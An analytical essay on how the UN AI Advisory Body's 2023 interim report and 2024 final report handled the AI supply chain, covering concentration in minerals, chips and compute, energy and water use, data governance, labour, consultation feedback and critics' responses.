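# How the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's 2023–2024 reports treated the AI supply chain

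## The Advisory Body and its interim report, December 2023

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 39 experts of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), an interim report published that December, set out principles and functions for global governance without proposing any institution. A second report with the same title followed in September 2024 and made recommendations. An AI system needs chips, electricity, water, minerals and data, and a few countries and companies control several of these inputs. The interim report discussed computing power and data at some length, energy and water briefly, and minerals not at all.

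### Mandate and membership

Guterres launched the Advisory Body at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023. In remarks that the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he said that AI expertise was concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries" and that this could deepen global inequalities. He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year in three areas: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the "opportunities and enablers" that would let AI speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development targets for 2030. The recommendations would inform the Summit of the Future in September 2024 and the negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among states on digital cooperation. Guterres also expected the group to consider how to link the governance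 initiatives already under way. A UN press release titled *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023) repeated these points and listed a global scientific consensus on risks among the immediate tasks. Neither the remarks nor the press release mentions the energy, water or minerals that AI uses.

According to the United Nations, the members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. But *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of draft slides by the UN AI Advisory Body, gives a figure of over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired the group. The other members listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) include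 government officials, academics, civil society figures and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. None of the listed posts is in mining, electricity supply or environmental policy.

The terms of reference, annexed to the interim report, provide for 38 members and a member Secretary, all serving in a personal capacity for an initial year. The members had to produce a "high-level analysis of options" by 31 December 2023 and a second report by 31 August 2024, which could go as far as the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. They also had to avoid duplicating forums that already dealt with AI, and to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states, regions and industry. The members may have left energy, water and mining to others for this reason, but they did not say so in the interim report. They included "sustainability" among their ten cross-cutting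 themes and listed the environment as a sector for later study.

The Advisory Body had less than two months to prepare its interim report. It first met on 27 October 2023, met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, and published the report on 21 December. The text represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

### From mine to data centre

The AI supply chain consists of the minerals, chips, data centres, energy, water and training data that go into an AI system, and the labour that prepares the data. Mining companies and refiners supply materials such as silicon, cobalt, rare earths and gallium. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and packaging firms join the resulting processors to fast memory. Operators install the finished chips in data centres, which need electricity and usually water for cooling. Developers use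 these data centres to train models on large amounts of data, some of which workers have labelled by hand.

*UN Scientists* (2026), a summary of research at the United Nations University's institute for water and the environment (UNU-INWEH), estimates that running finished models for users, as opposed to training them, takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy. It puts the electricity use of all data centres, including those that do other work, at 448 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 945 by 2030. Each kilowatt-hour also uses water, both for cooling and at the power station.

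Control over the AI supply chain is uneven. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market in which one firm holds 90 per cent scores at least 8,100. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

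| Step in the chain | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |

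These figures are more recent than the interim report, but the pattern is not new, since gallium production already scored 9,401 in 2020. Akimitsu also explains why an input that costs almost nothing can matter so much. A price rise adds to a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about a tenth of one per cent. But if the metal stops arriving, the manufacturer cannot make the chip at any price. China's government put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023, the year of the interim report, and banned their export to the United States a year later.

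The Advisory Body did not use the phrase "supply chain" in its interim report. It wrote twice of "value chains" (paras. 19 and 67), both times as something to develop or upgrade so that more people could benefit from AI. Scholars disagree somewhat about which term to use. Both occur in the research that *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) reviews; Valdivia, for example, prefers *supply chain* for the steps from mineral extraction to the manufacture of chips and wires. According to that review, AI differs from other technologies in needing energy, water and minerals together, whereas minerals are the main issue for electronics and energy for digital technology in general.

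### What the interim report has on each input

The interim report gives the most attention to data, talent and compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. In paragraph 17, the Advisory Body wrote that these three now drive AI development and that only well-resourced states and large technology companies have access to them. It noted global shortages of top technical talent and of GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in AI. Paragraph 3 links the same three inputs to "geostrategic tensions" and talk of an arms race. The Advisory Body did not trace the supply chain further back or explain who makes GPUs, where they are made or why there were too few. It also gave no figures for the concentration it described. Later figures support its main point. UNU-INWEH found in 2026 that the United States and China had more than 90 per cent of AI-specialised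 cloud computing capacity.

The interim report devotes one of its five guiding principles to building AI governance "in step with data governance" and encourages public data commons, shared datasets on problems such as climate change and public health (para. 51). It describes "manual labelling labour" as an occasional supplement to the three main inputs (para. 17) and states more bluntly that some AI development relies on "cheap and exploitable labour in the Global South" (para. 20), but it makes no proposal on pay or working conditions. It does discuss standards for data labelling, but as a way to help developers and start-ups test and deploy their products across borders (para. 66).

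The interim report presents electricity as something that poor countries lack. It describes the "AI divide", the gap between countries with and without the enablers of AI, as part of a wider digital and developmental divide (para. 18). More than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, and many places lacked broadband, affordable devices and reliable power. The members argued that a country could hardly take part in AI without heavy investment in these basics. In paragraph 23 they therefore added electricity and communications infrastructure, "where needed", to the data, compute and talent that they wanted more countries to share.

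AI's own electricity consumption is a separate and much smaller theme. It first comes up in Box 1, a case study of how AI could help against climate change through flood maps, early-warning systems, emissions reporting and carbon removal. The box ends with a call to "keep an eye on" the harm AI could do to the climate through its energy and water consumption. According to UNU-INWEH, data centres already took 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban households.

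Box 3 of the interim report, which sorts the risks of AI by who or what is vulnerable to them, also mentions resources. Its entries for systems and ecosystems are financial stability, critical infrastructure and, last, "strain on environment/climate/natural resources". The economic risks in the box include concentration of power, technological dependency and the distribution of resources. Any of these could apply to a country that cannot buy chips, but the members did not connect them to chips or any other input. In paragraph 37 they wrote that the human and environmental costs of AI, "hardware as well as software", must be taken into account throughout its life cycle, because people and the environment are at the beginning and end of every AI process.

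Paragraph 37 is the closest the interim report comes to discussing mining. Its reference to the life cycle of hardware could be read to include both the extraction of ore and electronic waste, but the report names no mineral, mine or refinery. The members were aware of the subject. A week after publication, Artigas said in the UN News interview *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that AI had become important in geopolitics "in terms of who has access to raw materials and processing power". Artigas then described the group's own focus as wider access to data, computing power and digital skills, without including raw materials.

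In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) objected that the report paid too little attention to the environment. Kaye pointed to the climate effects of growing demand for computing power, and to the environmental and labour problems of mining rare earths. Kaye argued that a body so concerned with harms should at least address the conflict between AI's energy use and the UN's commitment on climate change. Kaye's remark that the environment makes "a late appearance", in the third of the report's seven functions, is slightly unfair, because Box 1, Box 3 and paragraph 37 mention the environment earlier. But Kaye is right about how little coverage there is. The interim report has five passages on AI's environmental costs, none longer than a sentence.

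### Measuring energy and water, and sharing compute

The most concrete environmental proposal is in paragraph 65. The Advisory Body wrote that "new global standards and indicators" could measure and track AI's environmental impact and its use of energy and natural resources ("i.e. electricity and water"), to guide AI development and help with the environmental development goals. The "i.e." limits the resources to those two, so the proposal covers what a data centre uses while it operates but not the materials inside it, such as copper, cobalt or gallium.

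Paragraph 60 assigns a related task to the first of the seven functions, a regular expert assessment of AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. The experts would report perhaps every six months on where AI was heading, and would also establish standards for measuring its "environmental and other impacts". The Advisory Body thus gave much the same job to a scientific function and a standard-setting function, and did not explain how they would divide it. It also did not choose any unit or metric, or ask companies to report their consumption.

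UNU-INWEH calculated that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 per cent on average, but increases its water footprint more than thirtyfold and its land footprint a hundredfold. An indicator for carbon alone would show only the improvement, and electricity and water figures would still miss the land use. In June 2026, two and a half years after the Advisory Body raised the idea, the same researchers were still asking international institutions to support harmonised measurement standards.

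The interim report uses firmer language on compute than on environmental standards. It says that such standards "could" come about, but under Function 5 it says that a new mechanism to widen access to data, compute and talent "is required" (para. 67). The mechanism would give academic researchers, social entrepreneurs and civil society groups the infrastructure and datasets to build their own models and to carry out research and evaluations. Paragraph 68 suggests pooling knowledge and resources, with incentives for companies to share research tools. Paragraph 69 adds training, especially in the Global South, and public pledges by technology companies. The heading of Function 5 also includes responsible sharing of open-source models, which the table of contents omits.

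This function draws on an analogy to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research (para. 23). CERN operates the world's largest particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly because none would build it alone. The Advisory Body imagined a "distributed-CERN" for AI, a network of facilities across many states and regions instead of a single site. It also mentioned Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, as a short-term example of sharing benefits (para. 22). Kaye thought the ideas sound but found the allusion to CERN somewhat cryptic. The interim report does not specify whether governments would order companies to share or pay them to, or who would enforce the arrangement across borders.

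Kaye was also puzzled that a report so concerned with concentrated power left out competition policy. Competition policy would reach only part of the supply chain, because the most concentrated steps are under foreign or state control and, as Akimitsu argues, no national competition authority can do much about them. The distributed CERN under Function 5 has a similar limit. It would let more people use computing power, but its facilities would still have to buy chips that depend on one company's lithography machines, another's packaging and one country's gallium.

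It would also put more data centres in places where power and water are short. UNU-INWEH cites Querétaro in Mexico, where expanding computing infrastructure draws on water supplies during long droughts. Anyone choosing a site for a shared facility in such a region would first need the measurements in paragraph 65, but the Advisory Body did not connect the two proposals.

The interim report's summary table also shows the difference in priority. In it, the Advisory Body divided its seven functions into 15 subfunctions and estimated how long each would take to set up.

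| Time to set up | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; convening and international learning; international coordination |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research and development; policy harmonisation; standard setting |
| 24–36 months | Norm elaboration |
| Over 36 months | Enforcement; stabilisation and response; monitoring and verification |

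No entry covers environmental measurement. The entry on standard setting, where it would seem to fit best, describes "standards for AI use", and the entry on scientific assessment describes a regular review of AI policies. Neither mentions electricity or water. Compute has no entry of its own either, though three entries, on access to benefits, capacity building and joint research, clearly support it.

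In its press release for the launch, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) said that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states held most of the data, computing power and talent. Neither the press release nor the questions on which the Advisory Body invited comments until 31 March 2024 mentioned AI's energy or water use.

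## What the 2024 consultation asked for

The Advisory Body spent the first half of 2024 collecting reactions to its interim report. eTrade for all's *Final Report*, a web page from a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The members and their staff also held 18 expert discussions ("deep dives") and more than 50 consultation sessions. Over 2,000 people took part. Some submissions raised energy, water and minerals, but the Advisory Body mentioned none of these when it summarised the feedback on its principles.

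### Questions and meetings

Box 4 of the interim report lists the questions on which the Advisory Body invited comments. Several concern compute and data, but none concerns minerals, energy or water. Respondents could still raise these subjects in the online form, which had a text field for each part of the report, such as "Opportunities and Enablers", and another for any other feedback. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* gives the limit for the field on enablers as 3,000 characters, or about 500 words. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital-rights organisation, had to divide its comments between fields to make them fit.

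The UN kept accepting submissions after the March deadline, according to the forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*. It told respondents that it would treat everything they sent as public and shareable, according to the page with the form, eTrade for all's *Interim Report*.

Annex C of the UN AI Advisory Body's final report lists 47 engagements between January and May 2024, including the World Economic Forum in Davos, a G7 meeting in Trento and visits to China and Silicon Valley. The annex places 15 in Europe, seven in North America and two in Africa. None of the engagements' titles mentions energy, water or mining, though two mention sustainability in general, and participants may still have discussed these subjects.

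IT for Change's *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report* says the deep dives were meant to bring in more voices and to review the opportunities, enablers and risks of AI in each area. Annex D lists 19 sessions on 15 subjects, one session more than the official count. Peace and security had three sessions, and agriculture and standards had two each. The environment had one, on 20 May, for which the annex gives no participants or conclusions. The Advisory Body summarised what it heard about children and about society in Boxes 5 and 6 of the final report. It did not include the environment among the examples of consultation topics in paragraph 126.

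### What respondents asked for on each input

At least eleven respondents published their submissions or articles based on them. They include the OECD (2024), IT for Change, the health research group DTH-Lab, Responsible AI UK, the Simon Institute and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. These eleven submissions are less than 5 per cent of the total and are not a representative sample. Most come from advocacy groups and research institutes, and none comes from a company or a national government.

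Four responses to the consultation show how differently respondents treated the supply chain. Derechos Digitales wrote one, and AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, wrote another, *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024). The third is from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2024), an international network of civil society groups. The fourth is from the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås, who wrote a blog post (2024) based on her submission.

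| Input | AlgorithmWatch | Derechos Digitales | APC | Nordås |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | Act on market concentration | Consider taxation and competition policy | Act on concentration; finance access publicly | Invest, as for development in general |
| Data | Notes bias in training data | Put data protection before data commons | Curb the accumulation of personal data | Settle cross-border flows and copyright |
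| Energy and water | Weigh consumption before using AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Minerals | Address resource consumption | Apply environmental law to the whole chain | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Labour in the chain | Address exploitative conditions | Apply labour law to the whole chain | Protect labour standards | Not mentioned |

Derechos Digitales had the most detailed proposals on mining and labour. It wrote that some countries benefit from AI while others bear the burden of electronic waste, precarious work such as data labelling, and "predatory mining", sometimes with child labour. It asked for global commitments and agreed oversight mechanisms so that AI production would respect environmental and labour law at every stage. It also argued that the UN should give governments information on compliance, because a single country has trouble tracing breaches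 along the production chain.

Derechos Digitales also wanted human rights impact assessments at every stage of an AI system's life. It called for prior consultation of indigenous peoples and participation by rural communities in any intervention that affects their rights, "at the infrastructural level or not", which could cover a mine or a data centre. The submission suggests certification as one tool but does not say who would certify companies or what would happen to those that failed. Certification would probably be hardest at the refining stage, where companies mix metal from many mines.

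Of the four, only AlgorithmWatch mentioned energy and water. It criticized the interim report's case study on AI and climate change for presenting early-warning systems as a contribution to solving the crisis. It argued that these systems help people cope with damage, while AI itself consumes "huge amounts of energy, water and rare earth minerals". The criticism is only partly fair, because early warning is one of several uses in the case study. The case study also ends with a warning about energy and water, which AlgorithmWatch did not acknowledge.

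AlgorithmWatch's more useful suggestion was to ask, before anyone adopts an AI system, whether a more energy-efficient method could do the same task and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to human rights and to "planetary boundaries", the limits within which the environment stays stable. This test would reduce demand for AI where a simpler tool is good enough, whereas the energy and water indicators that the Advisory Body had suggested in 2023 would only record consumption. None of the four commented on those indicators. AlgorithmWatch also doubted that cleaner energy would solve the problem soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed nuclear fusion, in which he had a business interest. Since fusion was nowhere near practical use, AlgorithmWatch assumed that fossil fuels and nuclear fission would have to meet the demand.

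The respondents disagreed about both the problem with compute and the remedy. APC wrote that the most advanced AI depends on a huge concentration of data collection, computing capacity and finance, and asked the Advisory Body to name specific measures against that concentration. It also wanted public financing to give all women access to AI infrastructure, and more attention to access in war zones and refugee camps. Nordås thought it premature to state as fact that the benefits of AI go mainly to a few states, companies and individuals. She argued that the first innovations may need investment that only large companies or rich governments can afford, but that the gains spread once AI is part of everyday software. In her view, poor countries need infrastructure and skills anyway, and AI is one more reason to invest in them.

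These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nordås was writing about the benefits of using AI and APC about control over its development. AI use can spread widely while a few companies still own the data centres. But wider use does not help a country that loses access to chips or cloud services.

Derechos Digitales disagreed more fundamentally with the plan to share compute. It wrote that international cooperation should not support countries' adoption of AI, whatever the purpose, and warned that spending on AI could take money from basic welfare programmes. It wanted cooperation to focus on information and on monitoring compliance. The Global Priorities Institute found the interim report too favourable to openness in AI and asked for a more explicit account of the risks. Open models matter for the supply chain because a country that can adapt an existing model does not have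 to pay to train its own.

The main dispute about data was over the interim report's principle on data governance and data commons. Derechos Digitales thought that combining the two could make the principle meaningless. It wanted strong data protection first, and a rule that nobody may use data from public services to train AI without the knowledge and consent of the people concerned. Kaye likewise found that the principle refers to the conflict between privacy and access to data but offers no way to resolve it. Nordås pointed out that forcing platforms to share data with start-ups could break privacy and security rules, but was more worried about barriers to data moving between countries. Developers in small markets need data from abroad, and states had just dropped cross-border data flows from the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. Nordås also asked for legal certainty on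 whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.

Kaye and Derechos Digitales both recommended the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the interim report does not cite. These principles set out what companies should do about harm connected with their business, including harm caused by suppliers. The Advisory Body could have applied this existing UN standard to mines, refineries and data-labelling firms.

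### The Advisory Body's summary of the feedback

Box 7 of the final report summarises feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's five guiding principles. Human rights had the strongest support across all stakeholder groups. Many respondents wanted more detail on how to put the principles into practice, and some asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Respondents often raised concerns about accountability for harmful AI, along with suggestions for addressing the concentration of technological capacity and market power.

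The box covers data at greater length than any other supply-chain input. Governments asked for international guidelines with strong privacy protection, academics wanted early action, and companies stressed that data rules should complement AI rules. International organisations and civil society groups argued that AI developers should have non-exclusive access to training data, so that no single company could deny its competitors a dataset they need. Respondents also told the Advisory Body that it had not explained well enough how developers' sourcing, use and non-disclosure of training data across borders threaten rights and lead to economic concentration (final report, para. 142). Many stakeholders wanted detailed strategies for pooling global resources to build capacity (para. 145).

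Box 7 contains nothing on energy, water, minerals or working conditions in the supply chain, although Derechos Digitales and AlgorithmWatch had raised them. This may be partly because the box covers comments on the five principles, none of which is specifically about the environment. The Advisory Body also did not report how many respondents made each point, so readers cannot tell whether these concerns were common or rare.

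### Two surveys of experts

The Advisory Body commissioned two surveys from its secretariat, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET). For the first, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, OSET invited people from its own networks and those of the Body's members, including participants in the deep dives. It then used referrals to reach regions with few respondents. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries answered. They rated, from 1 to 5, how concerned they were that harm in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

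About 55 per cent of respondents were concerned or very concerned about environmental harms, which come eleventh in the chart. The exact rank means little, because intellectual property violations are listed just above with about 54 per cent. Damage to information integrity came first with 78 per cent. Inequality arising from control and ownership of AI, the area closest to the concentration of compute, had 74 per cent. Annex E also breaks the answers down by group.

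| Group | Respondents | Average concern about environmental harms |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67 | 3.87 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 3.62 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 175 | 3.51 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.46 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.23 |
| Women | 155 | 3.83 |
| Men | 191 | 3.29 |

African respondents were the most concerned, but they also gave above-average scores in most other areas. The gap between women and men was the third largest of the 14 areas, after human rights violations and discrimination. Because OSET recruited through networks and referrals, the figures apply to these respondents, not to AI experts in general.

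The wording of the question also matters because OSET's examples of environmental harm were energy consumption and carbon emissions, not water or minerals. OSET also asked about harm getting worse within 18 months, so an expert who considered the damage from mining severe but stable would have had reason to choose a low score.

For the second survey, the Opportunity Scan, OSET invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 from 38 countries answered between 9 and 21 August 2024, only weeks before the Advisory Body had to finish its report. Respondents who knew lower-income countries well rated 13 barriers to using AI there for economic growth and the Sustainable Development Goals. Less access to compute scored 4.44 out of 5, based on 71 answers, just below poorer technological and communications infrastructure at 4.46. Difficulties with training and keeping talent came next. A lack of international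 governance and standards, the Advisory Body's own subject, scored lowest at 3.71. Electricity was not listed separately.

OSET asked only about the possible benefits of AI, so respondents could not report a drain on resources. On the survey's scale, 1 meant no positive impact and 2 a minor one. Respondents rated AI's expected positive impact on clean water and sanitation over the next three years at an average of 2.08 in richer countries and 1.73 in poorer ones. Someone who expected data centres to drain a local reservoir could only choose 1, the same answer as someone who expected no effect. In a study cited in Box 11 of the Advisory Body's final report, Ricardo Vinuesa and others counted both positive and negative effects, and found that AI could help with 134 of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 59.

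## The final report, September 2024, and its critics

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before the Summit of the Future opened in New York. It made seven recommendations, which the UN described in a press release as "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts. Three would widen access to compute or training data. None of the seven sets a specific task concerning the energy, water or minerals that AI consumes, although the members now listed all three among AI's risks.

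### The seven recommendations

Recommendation 1 is for a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts, who would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. Recommendation 2 is for a policy dialogue in which governments and other stakeholders would meet twice a year. Recommendation 3 is for an AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of existing standards and look for gaps. A capacity development network (Recommendation 4) would connect training and computing centres, a global fund for AI (5) would help pay for them, and a global AI data framework (6) would set common principles for training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat (7) would support the rest.

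The terms of reference also allowed the Advisory Body to propose an international agency. The members discussed one at length but did not recommend it for the time being.

| Input | What the members wrote | Recommendation that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | A reason for global governance (para. 42); a risk of excessive consumption (Box 4) | None |
| Water | A risk of excessive consumption (Box 4) | None |
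| Energy | The same risk; few agreed standards (para. 115); poor countries need a reliable supply (para. 129) | 4, indirectly (para. 155) |
| Compute | Cost, scarcity and location (paras. 134–137) | 4 and 5 |
| Data | Missing data, secrecy and concentration (paras. 138–142) | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Labour | Decent conditions for data annotators and content moderators (Box 2) | None |

### Minerals, energy and water

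The Advisory Body mentioned minerals early in its argument for global governance, writing that AI's raw materials, "from critical minerals to training data", come from all over the world (para. 42). Critical minerals are those that matter to the economy and whose supply is at risk. This was a step forward from the interim report, which had named no minerals, but the members proposed nothing about mining or refining. In paragraph 43 they added that national rules end at the border, which limits what any single country can do about "complex cross-border supply chains". They listed compute infrastructure, training data and energy sources as parts of these chains, but not minerals.

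Box 4, the list of AI's risks, now has a separate heading for the environment, which in 2023 shared one with financial stability and critical infrastructure. The only entry under the new heading is "Excessive consumption of energy, water and material resources", with "rare minerals" as an example. "Rare" is a less useful word than "critical", because the supply of a mineral can be at risk even if there is plenty of it in the ground. The risk with gallium, for example, is that China produces nearly all of it.

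As in 2023, the members discussed both poor countries' lack of electricity and AI's consumption of it. They wrote that low- and lower-middle-income countries cannot build AI capabilities without reliable power for data centres and computers, and supported calls to invest in basic digital infrastructure (para. 129). But power supply is not among the five uses that Recommendation 5 lists for the fund. The members mentioned AI's energy use "at a time of climate crisis" in the executive summary, and warned that AI may make climate change worse (para. 127). They also suggested climate impact as a possible topic for the policy dialogue (para. 108).

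Energy is a minor consideration in Recommendation 4, the capacity development network. In paragraph 155, the members cited the rising energy use of training and running models as a reason to link computers and share time on them, since some machines would otherwise stand idle. Sharing could save energy if it made new data centres unnecessary, but it could also increase consumption because more people would be using the machines.

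The members retreated most clearly on measurement. The interim report had suggested new global standards and indicators for AI's use of electricity and water. The final report noted that "there are few agreed standards concerning energy consumption and AI" (para. 115), and did not mention water in this context. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards that the main standards organisations had adopted by June 2024. The members did not want the UN to add to them (para. 117), and proposed that the standards exchange should identify "gaps where new standards are needed". Energy was an obvious gap to start with, since the members had already found it, but Recommendation 3 does not mention it. In 2023 the members had also wanted a scientific body to help set standards for measuring environmental impacts, but the 2024 mandate for the proposed scientific panel covers only reports and research digests.

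The rest of the final report does not fill this gap. Its conclusion mentions climate change only as a warning about passing risks on to future generations. The annexes contain no proposal on any resource. Box 15, which lists what the AI office might do in its first year, has no entry on environmental measurement. A chart of UN documents that apply or may apply to AI has headings for health, trade, education and other fields, but none for the environment.

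### Where the computing clusters are

In a subsection on compute, the Advisory Body called access to it one of the biggest barriers for AI companies in the Global South and for many start-ups elsewhere. Most developers rent it from large cloud companies. The members thought competition might bring "more diverse sources of hardware" over time, but expected the shortage to last for the foreseeable future (para. 135). They did not explain which steps in chip production cause the shortage. Competition from new chip designers would not end the dependence on ASML and TSMC.

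In paragraph 134, the members wrote that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" was in a developing country. Their source was the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard mathematical test. They did not define "developing country", and the claim depends on the definition. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, classifies both China and Brazil as developing economies. On the June 2024 list, China had two machines in the top 20, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, and Brazil's oil company Petrobras had one in the top 100, Pégaso.

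The two Chinese machines are old and do not use GPUs, so they might not count as "capable of training large AI models". Pégaso is harder to exclude because it has about 2,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a type that many developers used to train language models. The claim is therefore wrong under UNCTAD's classification, though it holds for low-income countries.

The ranking is also a poor measure of AI capacity. The members acknowledged in a footnote that most of the clusters have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. Submission is also voluntary, and many technology companies do not submit their AI clusters. Since most of these companies are in rich countries or China, a full count would probably show an even wider gap between those countries and the rest of the world. Another figure in the same paragraph, that two countries have half of the world's hyperscale data centres, supports the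 general point better.

Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), an analysis by a human rights organisation that had supported the members' work, repeats the claim in a stronger form. It leaves out "top 100" and states that developing countries have no high-performance clusters at all. The final report contradicts this, because it counts one African country among the hosts of the top 300.

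### The network and the fund

The capacity development network is a more detailed version of the "distributed-CERN" from 2023. The Advisory Body wanted at least one or two centres in each region, where researchers and social entrepreneurs could use computing time, training data and expert help for local projects. The AI office could help arrange access. The members named two practical obstacles: different kinds of hardware do not work together easily, and a shared machine must still give priority to urgent work such as weather forecasts (para. 136).

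The fund would pay for shared computing, testing tools, datasets and a collection of models. The members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving a minimum capacity to countries that could not otherwise afford one. They did not promise access to compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire" (para. 159). Box 13 gives the example of small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards the running costs.

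Box 8 estimates that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The members called this less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. A more useful comparison is in a footnote, which reports that a company in the Global South had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model. The fund's annual budget would equal about 5 to 14 such runs, but it would also have to cover talent, training data, model development and collaboration between disciplines. If the budget were split equally among compute and these four uses, compute would receive $70 million to $200 million a year, enough for about one to three runs.

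The fund could still be useful, because small models cost far less to train. According to the same footnote, the company would have paid "many times less" if it had owned its GPUs instead of renting them. A fund that bought chips could therefore provide more computing than the comparison suggests, although it would have to replace them regularly. Participants in a 2025 workshop said that the working life of GPUs is often only two to three years (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain*).

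Raising the money could be harder than spending it well. The Advisory Body described the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for the Sustainable Development Goals, which received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. The AI fund would need at least six times that amount. Companies had given the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023. They might give spare computing time more readily than cash, but the Advisory Body offered no evidence of this.

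### Data and labour

Data is the only input with its own recommendation. The Advisory Body was particularly concerned about "missing" data from people and places that existing datasets barely cover. About half of the leading health datasets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Developers elsewhere may be unable to buy the data they need because some data holders sign exclusive contracts with large AI companies (para. 169).

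Under Recommendation 6, a UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law would start work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. One tool would be the data trust, in which people pool their data and trustees decide who may use it, on terms the owners set. The framework would not create new rights or replace national data protection law, and its results "need not be binding law" (para. 170). This makes the framework easier for states to accept, but it also means that a developer could probably keep its sources secret wherever national law allows that.

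The members mentioned payment for data holders and creators but did not say how to set it. For the workers who label data, they asked in Box 2 for decent conditions along the whole AI value chain, "including often overlooked areas", but did not repeat this in any of the seven recommendations.

Some points from the consultation did reach the text. Kaye and Derechos Digitales had asked for the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and paragraph 79 cites them as an example of the UN's experience with holding companies to account. It does not apply them to mines or data-labelling firms. Kaye had also noted the absence of competition policy, which the members now suggested as a subject for workshops, while leaving enforcement to national and regional authorities. A footnote calls for "a thorough evaluation of trade-offs and alternatives" before anyone uses AI for social purposes.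 This resembles the test AlgorithmWatch had proposed, but omits energy.

### What critics found missing

Timcke (2024), in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, made the most direct criticism of how the final report treats the supply chain. Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, objected that the report turns attention away from AI's material basis: where data centres are, which laws govern them and who controls them. Timcke thought appeals to shared commitments were unlikely to settle these matters.

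The members did look at location, giving figures on computing clusters and data centres, but Timcke is right about control. A regional computing centre would be subject to its host country's laws and would depend on a foreign supplier for chips. The members did not discuss whether the host government could read users' data or cut off a neighbouring country's access, or what would happen if the supplier's government stopped exports.

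Timcke also thought the final report gave less prominence to the concentration of power than the interim report had, and saw no concerted effort to direct investment to the Global South. The global fund partly answers the second criticism, since shared computing is first on its list of uses. But its budget is tiny next to private spending. OpenAI alone had announced $500 billion of infrastructure by the time of the 2025 workshop.

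One possible defence of the Advisory Body is that other parts of the UN were already working on resources, and it had to avoid duplication under its terms of reference. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2024*, published in July, covered the environmental effects of digital technology from mining through use to waste, and reported that making a two-kilogram computer takes about 800 kilograms of raw materials. Guterres had also convened a Panel on Critical Energy Transition Minerals in April 2024. On 11 September, eight days before the Advisory Body's report, that panel recommended a global framework for tracing minerals and a fund to deal with abandoned mines.

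UNU-INWEH projected in 2026 that the water footprint of data centres would equal the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, and that their land footprint would exceed 14,500 square kilometres.

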